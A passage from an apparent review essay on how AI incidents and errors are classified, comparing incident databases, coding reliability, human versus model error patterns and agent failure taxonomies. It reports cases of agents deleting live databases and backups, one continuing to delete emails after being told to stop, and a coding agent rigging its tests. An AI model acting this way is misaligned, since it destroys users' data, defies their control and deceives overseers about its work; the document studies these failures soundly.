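(1.20 + 2.43) / (1.20 + 2.43 + 3.78) = 0.49

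The annotators were probably not sure of every goal, but if they were, they can have been sure of only about 39 per cent of the methods and causes combined. A count of GMF's failure causes that doesn't separate "known" from "potential" therefore includes many educated guesses.

Consulting earlier incidents can also spread coding errors. Suppose a coder wrongly blames biased training data for one translation failure. The next coder to handle a translation failure will see that label and may repeat it, and after a few rounds the database will appear to show that biased data is the usual cause of translation failures. Two coders may also agree only because they consulted the same records, which would inflate their kappa.

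GMF has no fixed list of labels, so coders can add a label when a new kind of system appears. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on pre-transformer methods would now put most incidents under "other". But with an open list, two coders may give the same cause different names.

### CSET's harm taxonomy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built its classification around harm. Its current framework, also hosted by the database, distinguishes tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and uses categories such as injury, financial loss and violations of human rights.

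An earlier CSET taxonomy also had a field for causes. Two annotators classified each incident independently before a peer review. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists the results for about 100 incidents:

| Factor within the AI system | Definition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
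| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system while it ran | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

The numbers add up to 118 because some incidents have more than one factor. The Tempe crash would arguably fit all three. Uber did not intend its car to hit a pedestrian, the woman was crossing where the software did not account for pedestrians, and the operator could not take control in time.

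"Specification" refers to intention, as Reason's "slip" does, but to the intention of the designer or operator, whom an investigator can interview. Read literally, the term covers almost every accident, because designers rarely intend accidents. The annotators must have read it more narrowly, since they applied it to fewer than half of the incidents.

Harm was sometimes harder to establish than cause. The annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred or been narrowly avoided in 44 incidents, twice as many as had an unclear cause. A newspaper may explain how a face-recognition system misidentifies people but find no one who was harmed.

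### Other collections and what they count

AIAAIC, an independent repository that covers AI, algorithms and automation, held 2,249 records in June 2026. Its editors select incidents and controversies by hand and record risks, harms, sectors and how organisations governed the system. The OECD's monitor groups news stories about the same event and records the type of harm, its severity, who was affected and where. Neither requires an explanation of how the failure happened.

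Wang and colleagues compared the 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AI Incident Database records whose titles contained the word "agent", and found only six incidents in both, or 20 per cent of the 30 different incidents. Some of the gap comes from wording, since an incident's title may contain "agent" in one database and "bot" in the other, but a researcher who relied on either database alone would probably miss many cases.

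Databases also define incidents differently. The OECD requires an incident to have led to harm, though its monitor also tracks hazards, which have not yet caused any. AIAAIC's definition includes events that could cause harm. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot has no documented victim, so whether it counts as an incident depends on the definition. A researcher who switches databases can therefore find a different trend in "AI incidents".

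### MIT's causal taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects warnings about what might go wrong, whereas the incident databases collect reports of what did. In its 2026 version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, nearly all published after 2020. They classified the risks twice, by the kind of hazard or harm and by cause. The causal taxonomy has three fields, and coders choose one option in each:

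| Field | Options and share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

These shares describe what people have written about, not how often things go wrong. If ten documents warn about biased hiring software, the repository can contain ten such risks, even if the problem is rare. The coders recorded causes as each document presented them and tried not to infer intent. This makes the coding more faithful to the documents, but a writer's choice of words can determine which cause they record.

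A more detailed breakdown shows that the documents describe risks attributed to humans as intentional more often than risks attributed to AI. Intentional human acts account for about 23 per cent of all coded risks, or roughly 60 per cent of those attributed to humans. Intentional acts by AI account for between 8 and 10 per cent of all coded risks, or about a fifth to a quarter of those attributed to AI. The AI figures are ranges because the published table omits any combination below 2 per cent.

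### Whose expectation makes an outcome intentional?

Slattery and colleagues define a risk as intentional if it occurs "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". When a person uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the person has the goal and expects the outcome. When an AI system causes the risk, the definition does not specify whether the system or the people who built it must expect the outcome.

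Their explanation of the field doesn't settle the matter. One example of an intentional risk is an AI system that somebody has programmed to act deceptively, where the expectation is the programmer's. But the repository also has a category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, where it would be natural to count the system's expectation. The choice can reverse the label:

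| Event | If the developer's expectation counts | If the AI system's expectation counts |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot deceives customers because its developer built it to | Intentional | Unclear, since the chatbot may not represent the deception at all |
| A coding agent writes that it will rig its tests, then does so | Unintentional | Intentional |
| A coding agent deletes a live database that it took for a test copy | Unintentional | Unintentional |

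Two careful coders could agree on all the facts and still code the first two events differently. For the same reason, the 8 to 10 per cent of risks coded as intentional and caused by AI may include both deceptive products and systems that deceive on their own account. Consumer law might address deceptive products, but it would do little about an agent that has learned to rig its tests.

Taking the AI system's expectation into account also raises the problem of evidence again, because a coder who has only a news report usually lacks the agent's written reasoning and any way to test it.

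An expected outcome also isn't always intended. A company that trains a large model expects to use a lot of electricity, though that isn't its aim. The resulting environmental harm could count as intentional under the repository's definition, but most people would call it a side effect.

Under CSET's early taxonomy, annotators chose "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it had expected, according to the AI Incident Database. They therefore did not have to decide whose expectation counted. If an agent rigs its tests and nobody responsible expected that, the incident counts as an accident, regardless of what the agent wrote.

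| | MIT repository | CSET's early taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What coders classify | Risks described in documents | Reported incidents |
| Whose expectation counts | Unspecified when the entity is an AI system | A person or organisation responsible for the system |
| Intentional, or deliberate or expected | 35% | 4 incidents |
| Unintentional, or accident | 35% | 72 incidents |
| Other or unclear | 30% | 24 incidents |

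The repository includes many warnings about criminals and governments misusing AI, while the CSET sample is small and consists of events that reporters noticed. The table therefore does not show that people worry too much about intentional harm. A fair comparison would apply both definitions to the same incidents.

CSET's wording also has a drawback, because it concerns the system's behaviour and not the harm. If a housing agency's software rejects applicants exactly as its managers specified, and the rule turns out to discriminate against disabled people, the incident would count as "deliberate or expected" even if the managers never meant to discriminate. Still, an investigator could use emails and design documents to find out what the managers expected, which makes the field more practical than one that depends on what the software expected.

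### Can experts and models apply the MIT taxonomy?

Three people coded the repository's risks, with one reviewer assigned to each risk and team discussion where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can categorise new risks reliably. Without such a test, nobody knows how much the balance between AI and human causes depends on who did the coding.

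The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now applies the same taxonomy to incidents. It uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, about as many as the database holds. The team has used spot checks to correct the model but has not completed a systematic validation study.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents using five taxonomies, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the consensus.

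The models had the most trouble classifying risk level under the EU AI Act. Four of the eight had a negative kappa against the consensus, on a version of kappa for ordered categories that counts large disagreements more heavily. The reviewers reached only 0.56 on this field and 0.31 on severity of harm. The causal taxonomy was the easiest for the models, and all eight did better on it than the human baseline.

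That sounds like good news for automated coding of causes, but the baseline was low. It measured how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, whereas the models' scores measured how often they agreed with the consensus. If the reviewers agreed on a share *a* of the ratings and settled every other rating in favour of one of them, their average agreement with the consensus would be:

*a* + (1 − *a*) / 2 = (1 + *a*) / 2

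Suppose two reviewers agreed on 20 of the 30 causal ratings, or 67 per cent. If each disagreement were settled in favour of one of them, they would match the consensus 83 per cent of the time on average. A model that matched it 75 per cent of the time would beat the 67 per cent baseline but still do worse than the average reviewer.

The causal score also combines entity, intent and timing. Timing is probably the easiest to rate, since most incidents in the database involve systems already in use. If a model got all ten timing ratings right and only half of the other 20, it would score 67 per cent overall. A model can therefore get a good causal score while performing poorly on intent, the least clearly defined field.

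The researchers improved the results for the EU AI Act by having Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models had disagreed with the consensus, and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. But the researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. They plan a larger study with separate test incidents.

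Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in 94 per cent of repeated runs and Haiku 4.5 in 69 per cent. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A perfectly consistent model could still apply the same wrong idea of intent to all 1,600 incidents.

### Coding what the user could see and do

Wang and colleagues based their categories on evidence in the reports rather than inferred intentions or mental states, and looked at what went wrong between an agent and the people around it. Starting with 200 incidents, they wrote short descriptions of each breakdown, grouped similar ones, and revised the groups over more than 16 rounds. This produced 12 failure modes, which they applied to 695 incidents. Two coders independently classified 139 of these to measure agreement.

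| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
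| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several failure modes. "High autonomy" means the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched the results. The coders agreed almost perfectly on this distinction (kappa = 0.95).

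The PocketOS deletion is a case of no timely intervention, because the agent destroyed the database and its backups in about nine seconds. A confirmation step would have helped. An agent called OpenClaw began deleting a Meta employee's emails and carried on after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer and end the process there. This was an intervention failure, because she had time to react but lacked a stop button that worked.

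Some of the categories still depend on mental states. "Boundary violation" depends on what the user understood they had delegated, and "unclear agent role" depends on whether people knew they were dealing with an AI. But these are people's mental states, and people can tell a reporter what they thought they had asked for.

The kappas are the best evidence so far that coders can classify agent failures from public reports. However, the two coders had helped write the definitions and spent many rounds discussing them, so outsiders might agree less. Some modes are also rare. Intervention failures make up 42 of the 695 incidents, so a sample of 139 would contain about eight, and one or two more disagreements would noticeably change the kappa.

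Incidents in the same category can have different causes. "Failure goes undetected" covers both a Deloitte report for the Australian government with made-up references and a coding agent's login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. These errors may have arisen in quite different ways, but nobody caught either in time, so the category suggests better checks rather than a repair to the model.

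The incidents can't show whether such checks work. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues reasonably say an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list. For less clear-cut cases, researchers would need to give the same agent the same task with different controls and compare the results, the kind of evaluation the paper recommends.

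The collection is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of all relevant incidents in the two databases. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, which suggests that the categories are adequate even though the counts are incomplete.

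The counts also do not show how autonomy affects failures. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so comparing them with low-autonomy incidents partly compares new systems with old ones. All 12 modes occur at both levels, but Wang and colleagues developed them from a collection in which 65 per cent of incidents were at low autonomy. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

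### The Agent Incident Registry

Neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC records how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) try to fill part of this gap in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records.

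The registry requires coders to address several questions about each event:

- Causal role: did the agent act, was it the target of an attack, did a person act on its output, or did someone merely elicit a response?
- Autonomy: how independently did the agent act in this event, whatever its maker advertises?
- Surface and trigger: which part of the system was involved, and what set the event off?
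- Guardrail: what safeguard was in place, and did it hold?
- Outcome: did anyone suffer a real consequence, or did researchers only demonstrate that harm was possible?

Every record includes a quotation from a source, and coders enter "unknown" if the source lacks the information a field requires. What happened to the safeguards is unknown in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487. A registry that requires these fields still can't make companies publish the logs and permissions that investigators need.

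Coders flagged even the causal role as debatable in 113 records, or 23 per cent. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their second reviewer checked labels that the first had already assigned. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells products for securing AI agents.

Separating real from demonstrated harm prevents a serious misreading. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of those with assistants, the least autonomous group, and 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous agents. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes harm nearly seven times as likely. But most of the assistant records come from researchers who found a weakness and reported it before anyone was hurt:

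| Source of the record | Assistants: real harm / records | Fully autonomous agents: real harm / records |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures in actual use | 6 / 7 | 30 / 33 |
| Researchers' reports and demonstrations | 1 / 76 | 2 / 26 |
| Total | 7 / 83 (8%) | 32 / 59 (54%) |

Among events in actual use, the shares are 86 and 91 per cent, a difference too small to mean much with only seven assistant records. The registry contains only disclosed events and has no count of agents that worked without incident, so it can't show how risky either kind of agent is.

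The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. It records 92 failures with no attacker, such as destructive commands that nobody requested, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. All 1,054 basic test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark use an attacker's hidden instructions, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a live database while trying to fix a login problem.

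### Was it the agent or the access settings?

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but this access let Kiro proceed without it. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Stricter review requirements followed the outage.

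This account rests on one AIAAIC entry, and such entries summarise media reports, so it isn't an established finding. It also leaves room for two explanations. One blames Kiro for choosing a drastic repair. The other blames the access settings, because anyone or anything with that access could have made the same change. The schemes handle the two explanations differently:

| Scheme | If the agent's decision was the cause | If the access settings were the cause |
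|---|---|---|
| GMF failure cause | A technical fault in the agent, marked "potential" | A new label for excessive permissions, if the coder counts them as part of the AI system |
| MIT entity | AI | Human |
| MIT intent | Depends on whose expectation counts, and of what | Unintentional, unless someone expected the outage |
| MIT timing | After deployment | After deployment |
| Wang and colleagues | Overextension of delegated authority | Overextension of delegated authority, if the access was originally meant for something narrower |

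A GMF coder could easily label the goal as something like software repair. The cause is much harder to label, because "Concept Drift" and "Distributional Bias" don't describe a decision to delete an environment, and the public account doesn't explain that decision. The coder could honestly label a cause as "potential", but that would add little to the reports.

In the MIT taxonomy's entity field, the coder must choose people, AI, or "other" as the cause of a risk. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI, which seems right for Kiro, but it also covers cases where the cause is unclear. Someone who later counts the "other" cases can't tell whether the coder thought both were responsible or didn't know.

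Intent is also difficult to classify. An agent that decides to delete and rebuild an environment presumably expects the deletion, to the extent that it can expect anything, but not a 13-hour outage. Coders may therefore label the same incident "intentional" or "unintentional" depending on whether they focus on the deletion or the outage.

The dispute affects Wang and colleagues' label less because the label describes how authority granted to an engineer ended up with an agent. But if Amazon had deliberately given Kiro that level of access for such repairs, the label would be wrong, because nothing was overextended. The failure would instead be the lack of a checkpoint before a destructive step.

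The agent's decision and its access settings can both be but-for causes of the outage, as with the crash in Tempe. The settings were necessary for the outage if narrower access would have stopped the deletion. The agent's decision was also necessary if an engineer with the same access would have fixed the bug without deleting anything. Amazon could test this by giving Kiro and engineers the same bug many times in a copy of the environment and comparing how often each chooses to delete. The permission logs would show whether the two-person rule applied to Kiro.

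Amazon should tighten the access without waiting to find out whether Kiro tends to delete and rebuild, because tighter access would also limit the damage from a careless engineer. Kiro's other users need to know if it has this tendency, since they have different permissions and may have no two-person rule. An entry that records only "human error" or "excessive permissions" would not tell them.

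## Do AI systems make the same errors as people?

Amazon could compare the errors of its engineers with Kiro's. Researchers have already compared people with AI systems, but on simpler tasks such as sums, picture recognition and logic puzzles. The results matter because error taxonomies and their safeguards come from studying where people go wrong. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders posted on Schneier's blog in January 2025, gives two examples of these safeguards. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do one task for too long, and hospitals mark the limb that needs surgery.

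Schneier and Sanders argue that AI errors differ from human ones in three ways:

- They do not cluster by topic. People err at the edges of their knowledge, but a model may be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats.
- They come without admissions of ignorance. A model sounds just as confident when it is wrong.
- They are inconsistent. A model that reasons well about a problem at one step may lose track of something basic at the next.

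The essay gives no data for these claims. It also lists some similarities between models and people. Small changes in wording affect both a model's answers and people's answers to opinion polls, and some tricks that get models to break their rules resemble those that swindlers use on people.

### Which questions models get wrong

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail on the questions that people find hard. They evaluated 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as changing a schedule. They used a survey to help estimate the percentage of people who would fail each item, which was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 97% for a 16-letter anagram.

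The models made more errors on questions that people find harder, but they also got easy questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but otherwise there was hardly any range of difficulty in which the models could be trusted. Someone who can add 50-digit numbers can nearly always add 3,913 and 92, and users expect the same of a model. Schneier and Sanders are wrong that errors are spread evenly, but right that success on hard questions is a poor guide to success on easy ones, at least for models of that period.

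Many of the problems that are hard for people are still hard for later models. *RIDE* (2025) compared difficulty ratings for mathematics competition problems, intended for people, with the accuracy of language models. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the rating rose. *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18 per cent of the puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong and 47 per cent of those for which all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles for which all three were wrong, so the best models are no longer likely to fail where people do.

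Errors also cluster by topic. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly everything correctly, and their few errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probability or involved changing scientific knowledge. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) ranked 62 questions by how much ten models' responses deviated. The quarter with the most deviation consisted mostly of questions on coding and specialist knowledge. The genetics result is more direct evidence, because a response that deviates is not necessarily wrong.

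Tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled results on marking short written answers and found that the answers human markers disagreed on were not reliably harder for models. People disagree when the marking guide is vague, while models have more trouble with children's spelling.

### Admissions of ignorance

Zhou and colleagues also sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no answer). Early models avoided many questions. Models trained further to follow instructions avoided fewer, but often gave wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Avoidance also did not rise much with difficulty, as it would have if models had declined the questions they were likely to get wrong.

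This supports Schneier and Sanders, but much of the early models' avoidance was text that could not be read as an answer, not an admission of ignorance. When the later models avoided a question, they more often said they did not know. The newest model in the study dates from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, most of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer did not count as certain. So models are not always as confident when wrong as when right, if confidence means the probabilities inside the model. But a reader sees only the text, which may express no doubt.

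### The same question asked again

An inconsistent model may change its answer when the wording changes or when the same prompt is run again. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 15 natural phrasings of each task. Models trained to follow instructions were more stable than earlier ones, though answers still varied for some tasks and difficulty levels.

*Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of language models as tools for medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several models made no errors in the runs they completed but failed to finish at least one run. A single test would have ranked them among the best. Failing to finish is a different problem from randomly changing judgements, but a medical school could not rely on a tool with either problem.

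People are inconsistent too. When picking the odd one out of three objects, people match the usual human choice only about 86 per cent of the time on a retest. Few AI evaluations report a comparable figure for people, and without one it is hard to say that a model is unusually erratic.

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in different words and combining the answers. People would find being questioned this way too annoying to tolerate. The method would not have helped much with the hardest genetics questions, on which different models gave the same wrong answers.

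### Error consistency

Difficulty ratings describe people in general. A stricter comparison is to give a person and a model the same items and check whether they fail on the same ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) named this measure error consistency. It is kappa applied to whether each answer was right or wrong.

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 pictures and each get 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so chance agreement is 0.68. Their accuracy is the same in every row below, but the overlap in their errors is not:

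| Pictures both got wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

The measure does not account for which wrong answers were given. If a person labels a cat a dog and the model labels it a truck, they count as agreeing because both were wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image-recognition networks of the time. In one experiment, they used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.33 between pairs of people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did. Kappa between the two networks was 0.71, so they had far more errors in common with each other than either had with people.

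Those figures are now history. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes from the same research programme and compared their errors with those of the ten people who had originally seen them. The table shows a selection:

| | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
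| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |

Much of the difference between 0.07 and the 0.59 recorded six years later comes from the pictures, since ResNet-50 itself scores 0.32 on the silhouettes. There has still been real change among the top models, as four of the 34 that were more accurate than people had a kappa at or above the human average. Athreya and Malladi treat Opus 4.6 as level with people rather than better, because with only 80 pictures its margin of error includes the human average. Kappa for pairs of people also varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81.

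Later models are not steadily more humanlike. Opus 4.8 came after Opus 4.6 and scored lower, and Sonnet 5 did no better than ResNet-50.

High accuracy can also keep kappa low. Suppose the person still gets 80 pictures right, the model gets 95 right, and the person also gets wrong all five that the model gets wrong. They agree on 85 pictures and chance agreement is 0.77, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or only about 0.35. A low kappa for a model that far outperforms people is therefore weak evidence that the model fails in unfamiliar ways.

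That explanation does not work for AI agents that search collections of documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and a range of agents on 500 questions. Their overall accuracy was similar, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.06 to 0.24 between people and each agent, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 between agents of similar ability.

Low consistency is useful in practice because a person and a model that fail on different items can check each other. In the example with 80 per cent accuracy, both are wrong on 12 items in 100 when kappa is 0.5, but on only 5 when it is 0.06. This assumes that the person answers independently. When Zhou and colleagues showed people a model's answers and asked whether each was correct, people often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. A reviewer who sees the model's answer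 first may lose much of the benefit of making different errors.

### Competence and performance

A difference between human and AI errors may come from the test instead of the system. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (how well someone uses it on a particular occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who performs well without competence by cheating and a knowledgeable student who performs badly because of panic. They argue that researchers readily discount a model's successes but seldom ask whether something incidental caused its failures.

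According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish what each can do from how each performs on a test. The survey notes that people often get instructions and practice trials, while a model gets neither. A model may also fail a test because it cannot produce the required format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the right answer.

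Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditions matter in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. In a standard set of picture experiments, people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise. People pick up little fine detail at that speed, whereas the models received the full image. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images for OpenCLIP, an open vision model, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. People averaged 0.43 with one another, so blurring closed more than half of the gap without retraining.

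The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the human average. Wolff and colleagues show that consistency tends to be highest when accuracy matches people's, so some of the gain in consistency may come from the model making about as many errors as people do. Wolff and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy partly unavoidable, since a model that outperforms people probably uses details that people do not.

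The choice of test items can reverse a result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cropped pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. Human recognition dropped suddenly at that point, by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while machine recognition dropped by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that machines lack. When other researchers let a machine choose the crops, the machine's recognition dropped more than people's.

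Reason's category of slips depends on the same distinction, because a person who slips could have done the task correctly. But people can excuse any failure by saying the model was competent, unless a specific change in conditions restores the correct answer. Competence is also limited comfort to users, because what matters to them is how an agent behaves under ordinary instructions. If it deletes a database under those instructions, the owner has still lost the data, even if the agent avoids deleting databases in a well-designed test.

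*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers may expect near-perfect grammar from a model before they credit it with competence, while they ignore people's grammatical slips. A fair comparison would either count these errors for both models and people or excuse them for both.

### Believable conclusions and bad logic

The best evidence of humanlike errors in language models comes from logic. Many people accept the following invalid argument because its conclusion is believable: all nurses drink water, some people who drink water play the piano, so some nurses play the piano. It is invalid because it's possible that none of the pianists are nurses. The flaw is obvious if the last two statements are about newborn babies instead of pianists, although the argument has the same form. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

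Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Both people and models were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. Both mainly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

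Arguments that people often got wrong were also harder for the models, even after Lampinen and colleagues accounted for whether the conclusion was believable. On much simpler inferences, believability had no significant effect on accuracy for either people or models. In a harder task, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, people and most of the models did better when the rule was realistic, such as one about a legal drinking age, than when it involved arbitrary letters and numbers.

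Later models differ greatly. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models, and 12 were more accurate when logic and belief agreed:

| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
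| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Size does not explain the differences, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Training a model to reason at length is not enough to remove the bias, as the Qwen model shows. The models with almost no bias also made almost no errors, so the problems may have been too easy to reveal a bias, as the simplest inferences were for Lampinen and colleagues' human participants. Harder arguments would better test whether the bias is gone.

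### From similar errors to similar causes

Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary for two systems to share a strategy but do not prove that they do. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer programs that sort a list into the same order by different steps. Similarly, a person and a model may both accept the argument about the piano-playing nurses for different reasons. The person may stop checking once the conclusion sounds right. The model may have learned from text by people who reason this way, or may favour statements that are common in text, much as GPT-4 did when it decoded ciphers.

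An experimenter could separate the effect of belief from that of frequency by testing conclusions that are plainly true but seldom written down. If the model accepts bad arguments for these as readily as for familiar conclusions, frequency is probably not the cause. Researchers can also look inside the model. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work that traced how a model handles such arguments and found that parts of the network that encode beliefs can interfere with the parts that do the inference. But *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) calls the mechanisms poorly understood, and psychologists still disagree about the mechanisms in humans.

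Different errors are stronger evidence about causes, provided that the person and the model took the test under similar conditions and had similar accuracy. The document-search results come closest to meeting these conditions. On questions where people and agents differed, 64 per cent of the failures specific to people were failures to understand the text. Of the failures specific to models, 43 per cent were failures to understand the text and another 43 per cent were failures to find the right passage. People also missed some questions that most models answered reliably, apparently because they were tired or overlooked a "not".

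A taxonomy based on the human failures in that experiment would focus mostly on comprehension and could include fatigue, a category that is no use for the agents. It would cover too little about finding the passage, which is where the agents need much of the repair work. On logic problems, however, the human category of belief bias describes many of Llama 3.2 3B's errors well and helps a developer choose which arguments to test. It is much less useful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made hardly any errors.

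How closely a model resembles people can change even between closely related tasks. Athreya and Malladi also tested models on counting groups of coloured points and on picking the odd one out among colours and objects. The models that behaved most like people on one task often did not stand out on another, with rank correlations between tasks from 0.15 to 0.62. Anyone applying a category of human error to an AI system therefore needs evidence from that system on that task, and has to check again when the developer releases a new version.

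## What a classification built for machines would contain

The alternative to borrowing categories from human error is a machine-native taxonomy, whose categories come from how engineers build and train AI systems and from what those systems do. Its designers still have to decide what makes two failures the same kind. There are four plausible bases:

- The trace: what visibly goes wrong in the record of inputs, written reasoning, actions and results.
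- Internal mechanism: which process inside the network produced the error.
- Origin in training: whether developers rewarded the wrong thing, or rewarded the right thing and the system learned something else.
- Statistical form: whether the system repeats one error or makes different errors when it runs the same task again.

Classifying AI failures by their traces requires very different evidence from classifying them by the mechanisms inside the model. Anyone with the logs can read a trace, but few people outside the companies that build large commercial models can study those models' internal mechanisms.

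### Failure modes in the trace

Most of the new taxonomies start from traces. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which covers teams of language-model agents that divide a task between them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from 150 traces of five such systems. They did not begin with a list of expected failures. Expert annotators read the traces, noted what went wrong, grouped similar notes and revised the groups as they read more. The result was 14 failure modes in three categories:

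| Category | Examples of failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step, or loses the earlier conversation |
| Inter-agent misalignment | An agent ignores what another agent told it |
| Task verification | The team stops too early, or does not check its result properly |

Three annotators labelled the same 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but a failure mode that occurs in 5 per cent of traces would appear less than once, on average, in a sample of that size, so the figure mostly reflects agreement on the common modes.

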